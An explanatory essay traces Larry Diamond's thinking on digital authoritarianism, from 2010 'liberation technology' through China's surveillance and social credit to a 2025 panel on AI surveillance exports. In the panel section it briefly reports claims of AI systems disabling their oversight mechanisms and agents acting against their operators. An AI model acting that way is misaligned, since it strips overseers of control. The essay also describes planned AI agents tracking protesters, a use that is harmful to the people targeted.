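# Larry Diamond's warning that AI enables digital authoritarianism

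## From "liberation technology" to alarm about Chinese surveillance, 2010 to 2018

Larry Diamond is a scholar of democracy at Stanford University, where he teaches and holds senior fellowships at the Hoover Institution and the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. He directed the university's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL) for six and a half years. According to his profile page there, CDDRL's *Larry Diamond*, he was founding co-editor of the *Journal of Democracy* for 32 years. In early 2004 he advised the American-led occupation authority in Baghdad on governance, and the next year he published a critical book about the occupation. He writes mostly about how democracies arise and decay, and he came to digital technology through that question.

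Since 2018 Diamond has warned about digital authoritarianism, in which authoritarian rulers use digital technology to watch, censor, manipulate and punish people. He is particularly worried about algorithmic surveillance, where software, and not only human watchers, identifies people and sorts or scores their behaviour. For example, a program might recognise a face on the street and look up the person's name. By 2019 Diamond was calling the result "postmodern totalitarianism". In 2010 he had written much more hopefully about phones and social networks.

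### The essay of 2010

*Liberation Technology* (Diamond, 2010) opened with the case of Sun Zhigang, a 27-year-old whom police stopped in Guangzhou in March 2003. He could not show a residence permit, so they sent him to a detention centre, where he died three days later after a brutal beating. A newspaper exposed the case, websites across the country copied the report, and an online petition against the detention rules gathered wide support. That June the government announced that it would close all of its more than 800 detention centres of this kind. Local officials later jailed the newspaper's editor, and in 2009 the authorities arrested the lawyer who had defended him. Optimists and pessimists about the technology could both cite the case, and Diamond thought both had a point.

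He defined liberation technology as any information and communication technology "that can expand political, social, and economic freedom". In practice he meant the computer, the internet, the mobile phone and the services built on them. Unlike radio and television, which broadcast from a centre, a phone network lets any user reach thousands of others quickly, which helps people organise without a headquarters. His best example was Malaysiakini, an online newspaper that two Malaysian journalists started in 1999 with about $9,000 of their own. By July 2008 it was the country's most visited news site. In March of that year, the ruling coalition had lost its two-thirds majority for the first time since independence. Diamond gave online journalism some of the credit but admitted that he could not separate its effect from those of a better-organised opposition and a more educated electorate. He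 also gave examples of people using technology to expose abuses and gather crowds. Some 45,000 Kenyans used Ushahidi, a service that mapped reports of post-election violence in 2008. In Manila in 2001, more than a million people, many summoned by text message, assembled within four days and brought down President Joseph Estrada.

China was the hard case for "liberation technology", and Diamond acknowledged the censorship there: 50,000 internet police, a quarter of a million paid commenters and a growing demand that people register their real names before posting. But he thought people were saying too much online for the state to monitor it all, and he pointed to their ingenuity. Young bloggers had invented a cartoon animal, the "grass mud horse", whose name is an obscene pun in Chinese. Its enemies were river crabs, whose name sounds like the official slogan "harmony". Charter 08, a manifesto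 for democratic reform, drew more than 5,000 further signatures in a month while officials were trying to suppress it.

The argument from volume depends on the limits of human attention. By Diamond's figures, China had one internet police officer for every 7,600 users. No officer can read everything that many people write, but software can read much of it. This ability is probably the largest difference between the world of the 2010 essay and the one he described eight years later.

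Diamond's early optimism came with warnings. He pointed out that the printing press had helped to build the centralised state as well as modern democracy, and that the Victorians had expected the telegraph to bring peace. In Iran, where protesters had filled Tehran in June 2009 after a disputed election, the government slowed the internet to a crawl and tortured dissidents for their e-mail passwords. Autocrats were learning and sharing what they learned, and Western companies were selling them equipment. Diamond wanted democracies to ban such exports and to subsidise tools for getting round censorship. But he wrote that political organisation and strategy, along with deep social and economic forces, would decide the contest, rather than better technology. According to CDDRL, Stanford's Program on Liberation Technology began in 2009, and Diamond opened its first conference in October 2010.

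### The *Atlantic* article of 2018

On 2 February 2018, *The Atlantic* published *China's Surveillance State Should Scare Everyone*, which Diamond wrote with Anna Mitchell, a student and researcher at Stanford. They described a system of control in which each part feeds the next.

The Chinese state holds police and identity records. Companies such as Alibaba, the online retailer, and Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, hold sweeping data on what people buy and write, and the government requires them to help with its spying. Combining these records under one name shows an official much more of a person's life than any one agency or company could see. The government then reduces the combined record to a single number, the "citizen score". An algorithm also compares faces in street camera footage with photographs in a national identity database, so that officials can identify a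 jaywalker or someone holding up a protest sign and link them to their record.

A high score might bring faster internet or a quick visa to Europe, and a low one might keep someone off a plane or train. If one person's political post can lower another's score, everyone who knows a dissident has a reason to drop them, and the dissident becomes a pariah without being arrested. People who fear that the government will read their data, record their movements and penalise them also stop voicing independent or critical opinions, which Mitchell and Diamond called "exactly the point of the program". The state does not need to punish many people, because they censor themselves in advance.

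A fair amount of the surveillance already existed in February 2018, but very little of the scoring did. The authors reported as fact that the government blocked foreign sites and constantly monitored the phones and social media of human-rights activists. They also reported that, according to Beijing police, cameras covered the whole city, and that officials in Fuzhou were publishing jaywalkers' names and even sending them to employers. In 2015, the police ministry had set a goal of building a video network that would be "omnipresent, completely connected, always on and fully controllable". The authors treated Sesame Credit, an Alibaba scoring app on which 100,000 people had boasted of their results, as a private precursor of the state's own score.

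They forecast flatly that the state's score, then voluntary, would be mandatory by 2020. The camera total for 2020 was also a forecast. They claimed only that the government would be technically capable of including friends and family in the score. Other details were guesses, some of them other people's. Commentators had speculated that buying nappies might raise a score, that buying alcohol or video games might lower it, and that unauthorised political posts would count against the writer. The text includes all these hedges, but its opening scene, in which the reader already lives with a score, leaves a stronger impression.

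In the 2010 essay, people invented puns and got round filters. They also do much less in this article, where they are watched, lose points and fall silent. As a remedy, the authors proposed that democracies abroad monitor and denounce what China was building.

### What became of the citizen score

The forecast was common at the time. Fortune (2016) had already reported that the Chinese government hoped to have personal scores in place nationwide by 2020, with fare-dodging and jaywalking counted against people. These reports described the social credit system, a set of records, blacklists and rewards, outlined in 2014, that is meant to raise compliance and trustworthiness. But *China's social credit score*, an analysis from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, found no large-scale scoring of individuals in the system's main blueprints. The State Council, China's cabinet, first raised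 a personal "integrity score" in late 2016, and only as something to "explore".

China had no single mandatory score by the end of 2020, and it has none now. *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*, a recent article from Cambridge University Press, repeats earlier scholars' finding that there is no universal scoring regime at national level. The fullest account of what developed instead is The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*, written after June 2024. Most of the system doesn't use scores. Its core is a set of blacklists, to which regulators can manually add offenders for acts such as fraud, dumping pollutants or making substandard medicine. At least ten million citizens are on one. The largest list belongs to the Supreme People's Court and names about nine million people who have not obeyed a court judgment, often over a debt. Depending on the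 list, a person may be barred from flying or taking fast trains, or may lose a loan or a professional licence. The penalties can be wildly disproportionate. The court blacklisted some companies over an unpaid fine of 500 yuan and barred their executives from flying or leaving the country.

Mitchell and Diamond were right that the Chinese state would keep people off planes and trains, but it does so through court orders, not, as they expected, through an algorithm that weighs people's opinions.

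Some cities did try to score conduct. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a research brief from another Stanford centre, counted 19 such systems among about 330 cities. A few came close to the fears in the article. MERICS notes that Suining reportedly took points off people for petitioning the government. Elsewhere the criteria included quarrelling with the neighbours, and volunteers did the scoring. According to The China Story, Chinese lawyers strongly criticised stretching "credit" to cover minor misbehaviour. In 2019 the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning body that runs much of the system, ordered that local points could be used to reward people but not to penalise them. Late in 2020 the central government began to close down the more extreme experiments. Rongcheng, the best-known example, made its scheme voluntary, and German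 journalists who went there in 2024 found that nobody cared about the points any more.

The examples of nappies and video games come from an executive at Ant Financial, Alibaba's finance arm, who had suggested that Sesame Credit might rate buyers of nappies as more trustworthy than buyers of beer, and that playing games could lower a score. The scores of a user's friends made up 5 per cent of the total. Much of what commentators feared from a future state score was therefore already part of a commercial product. The central bank had refused Sesame Credit a credit licence in 2017, before the *Atlantic* article came out.

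Official documents from the last two years are consistent with this. In March 2025 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System* (2025). It allows local governments and departments to assess individuals only as a guide to giving rewards, and bars them from using private information or anything unrelated to credit. Any penalty that reduces a person's rights needs a basis in law or regulation. A year later the State Council's *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026) ordered a national grading scheme for companies, with marks from A to D and a new evaluation at least once a year. GMT8 Press (2026) reported that in April 2026 the planning commission and other departments reissued the national list of permitted penalties, which now has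 14 entries. A national law on social credit has been in preparation since at least 2022, and in January 2026 NPC Observer's page tracking the bill, *Social Credit System Development Law*, still listed it as not enacted.

Local rules also have a commercial focus. The *Social Credit Regulation* (2026) of Chaoyang, a city in the north-eastern province of Liaoning, defines social credit as meeting one's legal and contractual duties. Some places still use personal scores to offer perks. In Xiamen, 999,000 residents have joined a scheme based on a personal "egret score" that spares them advance payments and repeated queues at 67 public hospitals, according to Xinhuanet's report on the new Fujian regulation (2026).

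China remains committed to collecting data. The 2025 Opinions make data sharing between departments the default and require the planning commission to assemble a complete credit record for everyone and everything the system covers. They also extend blacklists for serious offenders to the internet, and call for credit supervision of livestreamers and people who publish their own news. Backer (2025), commenting on the Opinions, argues that rivalry among officials over data, algorithms and punishments broke up the original grand design, but that the ambitions of 2014 have become more cautious rather than much smaller. In practice, The China Story found, agencies were still failing to share the data they had gathered. Even so, the merging of records, with which Mitchell and Diamond's account begins, remains official policy, though the final score does not.

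### Counting the cameras

Mitchell and Diamond's camera forecast contains a small error. They cited an estimate from IHS Markit, a market-research firm, of 176 million cameras "today" and a plan for 450 million by 2020. According to Hersey (2017), *China to have 626 million surveillance cameras within 3 years*, the firm's research put the number at 176 million in 2016 and expected 626 million by 2020. The difference, 450 million, was the expected increase, but the article gives it as the total. A summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, *China's 170 million surveillance cameras know your face* (2017), correctly gives the figure as an "additional" 450 million.

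The mistaken figure of 450 million happened to be closer to later estimates than the correct one of 626 million. IHS Markit later estimated that China had 350 million cameras in 2018 and expected more than 560 million by 2021, according to *Surveillance Cameras* (2020), a blog post that reproduces the data. A straight line between those points gives roughly 490 million for 2020. That number is rough because both points are one firm's estimates and the 2021 figure is a projection, but the number of cameras was clearly rising. McGregor (2020), in *The world's largest surveillance system is growing*, reported that China had more than half of all the surveillance cameras in use, and that government orders for surveillance equipment and services had risen by nearly 1,900 per cent between 2010 and 2019.

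The totals are weaker evidence of repression than they look, however, because China had only slightly more cameras per person than the United States. The figures in *Surveillance Cameras* work out to one camera for every 4.1 people in China in 2018 and one for every 4.6 in the United States. In the 2018 article, China differs in how it uses the footage. The police can match it to a national database of faces, and the party that runs the police also decides which gatherings are crimes.

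### Fear without a score

The argument about self-censorship holds if a state can connect words to a person and is willing to punish the person for them, even without a citizen score or any particular number of cameras. Freedom House's *China's Ever-Expanding Surveillance State* describes an order to investigate someone who had used a pseudonym to criticise Xi Jinping, China's leader, in a WeChat group with eight members. The order gave the critic's real name, address and phone number. Anyone who hears of such a case has good reason to keep quiet even among seven acquaintances. The case does not show how many people do keep quiet, and Mitchell and Diamond, whose argument was about incentives, did not measure that either.

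Online anonymity has continued to decline, as Diamond feared. In 2010 he noted the first demands for real names on blogs. On 4 December 2026, Chinese Human Rights Defenders (2026), a network of activists, reported new government rules on a national "distributed digital identity" system, which it expects to tighten state control over personal data and erode what remains of anonymity online.

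## The 2019 essay and book: digital control in China, disinformation in democracies

Diamond named this kind of control eleven months after the *Atlantic* article. In January 2019, the *Journal of Democracy* published four essays on digital repression under a joint title, and Diamond wrote the five-page overview. In *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, Diamond (2019) recalled that people had once hailed social media as "a great force for human empowerment and liberation". He had shared that hope. Now, he wrote, many saw social media as a major threat to freedom and stable democracy.

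Diamond argued that authoritarian rulers, above all China's, were using digital technology to control their own people, and that the way social media companies make money was harming democracies.

### Postmodern totalitarianism

The argument about China starts with data that companies collect for their own purposes. Governments want it too, because they can search it for threats to national security, which each government defines for itself. According to *To free or not to free?*, Figueredo Rodríquez's (2022) review of the essay, Diamond saw China as a state that follows people's digital traces for signs of "political and social reliability". His example was the social credit system, which he described as a system of scores, as he had in 2018. People in such a state may live much as they like, but their freedom is an illusion because officials can observe any part of their lives and act on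 what they find.

Stalin and Mao ruled by mass terror, and Mao put all of China through one deadly political campaign after another. A state with good enough surveillance, by contrast, can leave most people alone because of the self-censorship that Mitchell and Diamond had described in 2018. *Totalitarian China*, an article in the *Journal of Political Risk*, argues that Xi's government doesn't need mass terror because it has technologies that Hitler and Stalin could not have dreamed of.

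That contrast is too simple. The New York Times' *Democracy in Crisis* (2019), a review of Diamond's book of that year, noted that China was holding as many as a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in "political education" camps. Mass internment is terror in any ordinary sense of the word, and in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region, it accompanied exceptionally heavy digital surveillance. The idea of quiet control fits Beijing or Shanghai much better than Xinjiang.

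Diamond treated AI as the most notable of several advances that help authoritarian rulers. It mainly saves labour, because software can take over much of the watching and listening. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace centred his essay in the same issue on this point. The editors of Journal of Democracy em Português (2019) summarise him as saying that repression with AI needs far fewer people, less physical harassment and less money than conventional repression, yet can reach further. Feldstein expected other governments to adopt these methods once they saw them work.

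China had not yet saved much labour by then, however. Xiao Qiang, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and founder of the website *China Digital Times*, wrote the essay on Chinese methods. Xiao (2019), in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, cited state media reports that the government had hired more than two million "microblog monitors" to report posts to the censors. In 2010 Diamond had given a figure of 50,000 internet police. The jobs differ, so the comparison is rough, but the state evidently used a great many people as well as software to deal with the volume of online speech. It also used the courts. From September 2013, posting a defamatory rumour could bring up to three years in prison if 500 people reposted it or 5,000 viewed it.

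Xiao's essay gives the most detail on how the newer tools identify people:

- **Faces.** The video network that the government planned in 2015, under the name Sharp Eyes, was to cover 100 per cent of certain kinds of public space by 2020.
- **Voices.** The police ministry set up a laboratory with iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, in the province of Anhui in 2012. By 2015 it had 70,000 voice samples from Anhui alone, and in 2017 the ministry began trials of software that picks out a particular speaker on the phone.
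- **DNA.** The national police database held 54 million records, and official documents suggested a goal of 100 million by 2020. In Xinjiang, guidelines from 2017 required a sample from every resident aged 12 to 65, and the authorities gathered some of them through compulsory health checks.

Taking blood requires no AI, but a DNA record matters here because it identifies a person for life. Officials in Xinjiang filed it with the household registration, where they could link it to religion, job and foreign travel. Much of the rest was still planned or being tested when Xiao wrote. He also wrongly attributed the flight bans on more than 11 million people to "poor social-credit scores", when they came from blacklists. His strongest point is that the 2016 cybersecurity law requires internet companies to register users' real names and give investigators information on request, and that no independent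 court can stop the police from using it.

### What social media do to democracies

Ronald Deibert, who directs the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, gave the fullest account of the business model behind disinformation in democracies. In his contribution to *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, he described how companies provide a service, usually for free, and track what users do in order to sell targeted advertising. The longer users stay, the more the company learns and earns, so designers hand out rewards such as "likes" at unpredictable intervals to keep them checking. Diamond added that the companies also hold attention with a flow of shocking, infuriating or hilarious material.

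Users agree to all this, but they seldom know much about what they are agreeing to. Deibert tells of a software company that hid an offer of $1,000 at the end of its terms of service. It took four months and 3,000 downloads before one person claimed the money. He also describes a January 2012 experiment in which Facebook, without asking, changed how many cheerful or gloomy posts more than 689,000 people saw. Those who saw fewer cheerful posts wrote fewer themselves. A platform can therefore shift what people write, at least a little, though the experiment did not measure anyone's politics.

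Diamond named three ways social media damage democratic politics, in a passage reproduced in Democracy Digest's *‘Postmodern totalitarianism’?* People gather in echo chambers, where they mostly encounter views they already hold. Anyone can publish without an editor checking tone or substance. Organised groups, including foreign governments, can exploit this openness for political ends, as the Kremlin and its Internet Research Agency did in elections in the United States and much of Europe.

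The claim about echo chambers is the weakest of Diamond's three points. He partly conceded this, noting that social scientists disagree about whether politics is more polarised online than offline, and that many newspapers and cable channels also build echo chambers. A paper for the Kofi Annan Foundation (2019) sets out the sceptics' case in more detail: polarisation has deep roots, fake news is as old as news, and people have blamed every new medium since the printing press for the troubles of its time. The paper accepts these caveats but still finds dangers specific to the internet. Diamond's other two points hold up better against these objections, since neither depends on the internet having caused polarisation. Before social media, a foreign agency could not easily have posed as thousands of local citizens. It is much harder to establish whether such campaigns changed the result of any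 election.

Personal data links the two halves of the essay. Records detailed enough to target advertising can also show police whom a person meets and what they complain about. This is why Deibert regarded social media as one of the most effective tools authoritarian rulers have. The Kremlin's campaigns are another link, because they involve an authoritarian government exploiting the openness of other countries' networks.

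In other respects the problems are nearly opposites. Chinese citizens suffer from too much control over what they publish, while Diamond complained that democracies had too little. Only the Chinese problem depends much on AI surveillance. Social media companies use algorithms to choose what people see, but echo chambers, false rumours and Russian fake accounts would exist without facial recognition. *The Political Effects of Social Media Platforms on Different Regime Types* (2021) supports treating the cases separately. It finds that the platforms weaken strong democracies and intensify strong autocracies but destabilise weak autocracies, so some of the hopes of 2010 may still be justified.

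Figueredo Rodríquez objects that Diamond focused too much on authoritarian states. She argues that elected politicians misuse the same tools, citing Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used psychological profiles to influence American voters in 2016. She also thinks he overlooked how digital tools could help public deliberation. The objection about misuse is partly fair, since any kind of government can buy and use the technology. If a democracy is safer, it is because courts, journalists and voters can stop officials from abusing what they know, and Diamond's book of the same year is mostly about maintaining those restraints.

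### *Ill Winds*

*Ill Winds: Saving Democracy from Russian Rage, Chinese Ambition, and American Complacency* is a book about the democratic recession, Diamond's term for the worldwide decline of freedom and democracy since about 2006. Stanford Magazine's *An Existential Moment for Democracy?* (2019), a feature on the book, reports that 62 per cent of countries were democracies in 2006 and 51 per cent in 2017. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ill Winds*, a short review, Diamond blamed China and Russia most, partly because they had become better at influencing other countries' politics. He also thought American democracy was decaying from within and was too weak to resist them as a result.

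Diamond thought China's influence came partly from its success. A ruler in Uganda or Cambodia can point to Chinese growth as a reason to deny civil liberties. Diamond told the magazine that there was no evidence that this growth had required repression in Xinjiang or Hong Kong, and that Africa's democracies were growing faster than its dictatorships. But he did not expect the evidence to matter much to leaders who wanted an excuse for repression.

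Technology plays a smaller part in this story than the 2019 essay might suggest. Diamond drew up a twelve-step programme that elected autocrats tend to follow, and stricter control of the internet is step five. The autocrat first attacks the opposition, the courts and the media, and later intimidates universities and business, rigs electoral rules and captures the body that runs elections. Nearly all of these steps would have been familiar in the 1930s. Digital control makes such a takeover easier to sustain, but autocrats carry it out through old institutions.

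The Oslo Freedom Forum's *Ill Winds* lists three broad remedies: make the internet safe for liberal democracy, go after dictators' stolen wealth, and repair democracy in the United States. Diamond recommended "constructive vigilance" towards China, by which he meant cooperation on climate change and humanitarian crises, respect for the Chinese people, a firm defence against the theft of intellectual property, and enough restraint to avoid a war. In the United States, he wanted to end gerrymandering and the Electoral College, reform campaign finance, and adopt ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. If nobody has a majority, officials drop the candidate with the fewest first choices and pass those votes to the voters' next choices, repeating this until somebody does. This gives candidates a reason to court their rivals' supporters instead of insulting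 them.

Deliberative polling is one remedy for echo chambers. It surveys a random sample of citizens before and after they study and discuss an issue. In September 2019 Diamond and James Fishkin, the Stanford professor who has run these polls since 1994, brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for four days. The participants discussed five election topics in small groups, using a common set of facts. Democrats became less supportive of a $15 minimum wage, and Republicans became more supportive of the Paris climate agreement. The share who thought American democracy worked well doubled to 60 per cent. People who meet across party lines on good terms do moderate somewhat, but it is much less clear how to extend this to a whole electorate. Deliberation in America also would not reduce surveillance in Xinjiang.

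### Does the word fit?

The historian Sophie Joscelyne (2021) describes "totalitarianism" as a highly flexible concept that American politicians have long used as a weapon. In July 2020, Donald Trump applied it to "cancel culture". Anyone who applies the term to China needs to define it, because whether it fits depends a good deal on the definition.

Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, defines totalitarianism strictly. In Democracy Paradox's *Minxin Pei Warns China Has Descended into Totalitarianism* (2026), an interview about his book *The Broken China Dream*, he complained that journalists use the word for any brutal regime. Saddam Hussein's Iraq was brutal, he said, but not totalitarian. He thinks a totalitarian regime needs a party that controls the state, the army and the security forces, an ideology that promises a future paradise, and systematic terror.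 It also needs a leader with a personality cult, a controlled economy and total control of information. Pei thinks China today meets "at least four or five" of these conditions. He argues that the institutions survived Mao's death, but that Mao's successors stopped using them in the old way until Xi revived the practice, first with purges and a campaign against social media, then with the crackdowns in Xinjiang and Hong Kong.

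Pei's list does not include surveillance technology. He thinks the party bought it with its new wealth after the 1989 Tiananmen protests, to deter the social groups that growth had created from challenging it. Diamond, by contrast, thinks new technology could bring about a new form of totalitarianism. By Pei's test, a dictator who imported all of China's surveillance technology but had no such party would be better at repression but still authoritarian rather than totalitarian.

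The economy is the obvious difficulty with "neo-Stalinism", Pei's label for Xi's rule. Pei speaks only of an "attempted" return to state control and acknowledges that China has a large and dynamic private sector. Richard McGregor, a former Beijing bureau chief of the *Financial Times*, accepts much of Pei's history in *The Broken China Dream*, his review of the book for the Lowy Institute. But he doubts that the label fits a country whose leading makers of cars and batteries are private. DeepSeek, the AI company, also rose largely on its own, and the Soviet Union had no comparable companies under Stalin.

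This is a stronger objection to "neo-Stalinism" than to Diamond's term. A state can learn what people buy and write without owning the shops or messaging services, as long as it can make the owners hand over their records. Private companies in China have no real legal protection from the state, as McGregor himself says, and they gather far more about their customers than a Soviet ministry ever could. *Totalitarian China* uses a definition that fits this arrangement, counting a regime as totalitarian if nothing restricts the ruling party, however much economic freedom the party chooses to allow. But under so broad a definition, calling a regime totalitarian gives little indication of how much of people's lives the party actually controls.

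The Council on Foreign Relations' *Totalism and State-Society Relations in China* makes the best case against calling China totalitarian. It cites the political scientist David Shambaugh, who calls the period since 2012 a "neo-totalitarian era", and grants that the state has become more centralised and intrusive. But it notes that the zero-Covid policy, the furthest the state has reached into daily life, collapsed after the largest protests in decades. It also describes a WeChat group of nearly 500 people, mostly liberal scholars, journalists and entrepreneurs, who mock official diplomacy and argue about democracy. Censors have banned the group sixteen times, and each time it has come back under a new name. The article prefers to separate the type of regime from the state's reach into society, a distinction drawn by the late Tang Tsou, a scholar of Chinese politics, under which a party can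 keep its monopoly of power while its reach grows and shrinks.

The group's survival is only an anecdote, and the police may not much fear its members. Still, the sixteen bans show that the state can find its critics but has not frightened them into silence, so its control is not total.

Diamond's wording in 2019 allowed for this. He wrote that the new technologies "have the potential to fuel" postmodern totalitarianism. The University of Notre Dame's *The Rise of a “Brave New China”* (2019), the notice for a lecture by Xiao that May, similarly described China as "well on its way" to a digital totalitarian state. Pei, by contrast, was describing the present in 2026. He had already referred to "neo-totalitarian rule" in late 2025, in the China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2025), and Diamond also adopted the word "neo-totalitarian" that year. Yet Pei expects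 Xi's project to fail because hardly anyone in the party still believes the ideology. For China as a whole, the evidence from 2019 supports only a tendency toward totalitarianism. Xinjiang is the exception, because the camps, cameras and compulsory blood samples were already in place there.

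## Diamond on AI, China and democratic resilience, 2020 to 2026

After *Ill Winds*, Diamond wrote much more about the decay of democracy than about the technology of repression. In *Democracy's Arc*, his last essay as co-editor of the *Journal of Democracy*, he called the moment the darkest for freedom in half a century. The essay dates from about 2022, since the journal first appeared in 1990 and he co-edited it for 32 years. According to CDDRL, he also co-edited *Silicon Triangle* (2023) with James Ellis and Orville Schell. The book bears on the contest with China because AI depends on advanced chips, but it is about the security of the chip supply, not surveillance. *Diamond on Democracy* (2025), the index of his column in Persuasion, lists six essays between December 2024 and June 2025, mostly on Donald Trump and how to resist him.

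### The talk of April 2025

Diamond made his clearest statement on AI and China in these years in a few minutes of opening remarks at a Stanford panel on 28 April 2025. The Hoover Institution's *Digital Authoritarianism and Strategies to Promote a Democratic Digital Future* (2025) includes the full transcript. He argued that China was "surging into the lead in some areas of technological innovation" and could come to dominate more widely if the United States cut its funding for science and engineering and refused visas to the foreign researchers American laboratories depend on. He said this was his own opinion and that very few things worried him more.

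Diamond also said that China, which he called a "neo totalitarian system", was exporting tools of surveillance and control at an accelerating pace to less technologically advanced countries, including some that were still formally democratic. As power shifted towards autocracies, he argued, democracies would have less leverage to monitor and restrain this trade, and might also lose the will to help people defending their rights in those countries.

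In 2018 Diamond and Mitchell asked democracies to watch and denounce what China was building. By 2025 Diamond thought American policy was also part of the problem. That August, he told a student, Ge, in an interview in *Democracy in Blue Jeans w/ Larry Diamond* that he would closely vet visa applicants in fields such as computer science and bioengineering, because some may come under instructions from Chinese state institutions. He would admit everyone else. He said that many Chinese students share liberal values and that American graduate programmes in science would struggle without them.

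The evidence on political will was already fairly strong. In the same interview, Diamond said the Trump administration had dismantled or tried to close the foreign aid agency USAID, the broadcaster Voice of America, the State Department's human rights bureau and the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), a foundation that supports democrats abroad. Charles Mok, a former Hong Kong legislator on the Hoover panel, said that some American funding for tools to get around censorship had already ended.

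### Weber's four technologies

*Data-Centric Authoritarianism* (Weber, 2025), a report published by NED, prompted the panel. The title refers to rule that depends on collecting and combining very large amounts of data about the population. Valentin Weber, of the German Council on Foreign Relations, examined what each of four kinds of technology would add to the data that the Chinese state can use.

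AI lets the state analyse data it already holds. Weber's main example is the "city brain", which Chinese planners first set out in 2016. It searches feeds from traffic cameras, energy meters and city records for patterns and displays a live model of the city in a command centre. Officials can see vehicles, crowds and police units on one map and use it to decide where to send officers. In Hangzhou the system also clears a path through traffic for police vehicles. Software can help the police decide which protests they can safely ignore, and they can reach the others before a crowd forms. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, extend this approach to speech. They can detect anger at the government in a post that contains no banned words, which a keyword filter would miss.

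The other three are further from everyday use. Virtual reality headsets and devices that read brain activity could supply new data about people's moods and reactions. One researcher at a Chinese police university has considered brainwave monitors for interrogations, but Weber describes the current non-surgical devices as very inaccurate. Quantum computers could break the encryption that now protects messages, though Weber said on the panel that this was five to ten years away. A digital currency run by the central bank would let officials see payments without asking a bank or a payment app. Few Chinese have taken it up, because the apps they already use work well. Mok doubted that those apps were much of an obstacle, since the party controls the companies behind them and could nationalise them. Of the four, only AI surveillance operates on a large scale today, and Diamond noted that the technologies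 were moving at different speeds.

Weber told the audience that Chinese security officials could see on two screens what roughly 20 per cent of the population, "over 200 million people", was doing. A fifth of 1.4 billion is 280 million, and 200 million is only about a seventh. In his chapter on AI surveillance, he gives neither number, but writes that hundreds of cities have a city brain and that a few large urban regions have begun to link theirs. Even the lower figure is probably the number of people who live in areas covered by the screens, not the number whose movements anyone follows.

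Weber also described a scheme, outlined by Chinese planners, that is closer to automatic repression. An official tells a coordinating AI agent to prevent another protest. One subordinate agent identifies who attended the last one, and another traces their movements over 24 hours. A further agent might then message all their contacts, telling them to keep away. Mitchell and Diamond had expected a citizen score to isolate dissidents by giving their friends a reason to drop them, whereas these agents would contact the friends directly.

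Weber also raised the possibility of AI going "a little bit rogue". He mentioned cases of systems disabling their oversight mechanisms, and thought that agents acting for the Communist Party might act against its interests. Mok added that China, in its hurry to adopt AI, had paid little attention to safety. Diamond had finished speaking by then. His warning concerns rulers who have AI firmly under control, and he took no position on AI escaping human control in his talk, his two interviews of 2025 or his Berlin speech that November.

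### Who buys Chinese surveillance AI

Weber writes in his report that Chinese AI surveillance products are in more than eighty countries, including democracies. He also cites an industry estimate that the Chinese companies Hikvision and Dahua had roughly 34 per cent of the world market for surveillance cameras in the first three quarters of 2024. On the panel he went further and bet that Chinese surveillance technology was in every country. These figures show how far the equipment has spread but provide little evidence of repression, since market share counts a camera in a car park the same as one outside an opposition party's office.

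The economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) have better evidence on the politics of the trade. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, they assembled data on surveillance AI deals around the world and compared buyers by type of government. China exports substantially more surveillance AI than other countries do, and its advantage is larger than in other frontier technologies. A likely reason is that the Chinese state was a huge customer for Chinese companies and also gave them data to work with. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than strong democracies to import surveillance AI, and more likely to get it from China. They are especially likely to do so after unrest at home.

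The tilt toward autocracies seems particular to Chinese surveillance AI, rather than a result of China trading more with autocracies in general. In an earlier version of the paper, Beraja and colleagues found no such tilt in China's exports of other frontier technologies or in AI exports from the United States.

The effect of the imports is harder to determine. They coincide with a wider decline in the buyers' political institutions, but a ruler who has just faced protests may well buy cameras and weaken the courts in the same year without either causing the other. Beraja and colleagues therefore write only that China "may be exporting" its surveillance state. Their finding on unrest still supports a good part of Diamond's argument, because it suggests that governments buy the technology when they feel threatened by their own citizens. Neither that finding nor Weber's totals, which each describe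 a single moment, establish Diamond's claim that the trade is accelerating.

The trade may last, according to Weber, because systems from different makers do not work together and are expensive to replace, so a city that starts with a Chinese supplier tends to stay with it. Kuala Lumpur bought a "city brain" from Alibaba in 2018 to manage traffic and has since deepened its cooperation with China on related technology. Anyone can download some of the newer tools, such as DeepSeek's AI model, without a purchase. Weber reports that within weeks of the model's release, thousands of Chinese police officers were learning to write reports and search video footage with it, and that poorer provinces adopted it because it was cheap. A foreign police force could do the same, and other governments would have no contract to inspect or shipment to stop.

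### Selling cameras and exporting a system of rule

Sceptics have argued since at least 2019 that other governments cannot copy the Chinese system. Alina Polyakova and Chris Meserole thought then that most could not afford it and would be more likely to imitate Russia, which relied more on repressive laws and intimidation. Weber answers this objection convincingly. Zimbabwe and Uganda found the money despite being poor, Ecuador paid in oil, and China offers free trials, subsidised prices and state loans.

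Others argue that the equipment is little use without China's police and informers. Weber replies that many autocracies have plenty of both. China had about one uniformed police officer for every 700 people a decade ago, while communist East Germany had one secret police officer for every 166. Iran's Basij militia alone had roughly a million members in 2022. But a city brain also needs agencies that share records and people who can interpret them. Weber reports that some governments with vast surveillance networks store the data and use it only "haphazardly and inefficiently" against particular individuals.

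Mok had studied the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, and found that it was very difficult to export. Cambodia wanted its own but, according to Mok, had not succeeded, partly because the Cambodian state does not control the telephone companies as China's does. Weber counts Cambodia's plan to route all foreign internet traffic through one gateway as a win for Beijing. It is a win in that it shows what Cambodia's rulers want, but it does not show that they can run a firewall.

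Still, a government does not need the whole system to do harm. In Zambia, engineers from the Chinese company Huawei helped local officials get into the phones of opposition politicians, which the officials could not do alone. Mok made the same point about training and outsourcing, saying that Chinese companies can fill gaps in a weak state's abilities, often in the name of fighting cybercrime. China thus exports equipment and expertise quite successfully, but it has not exported the arrangement that makes its own surveillance so extensive, in which one party controls the police, the courts, the networks and the companies that hold the data.

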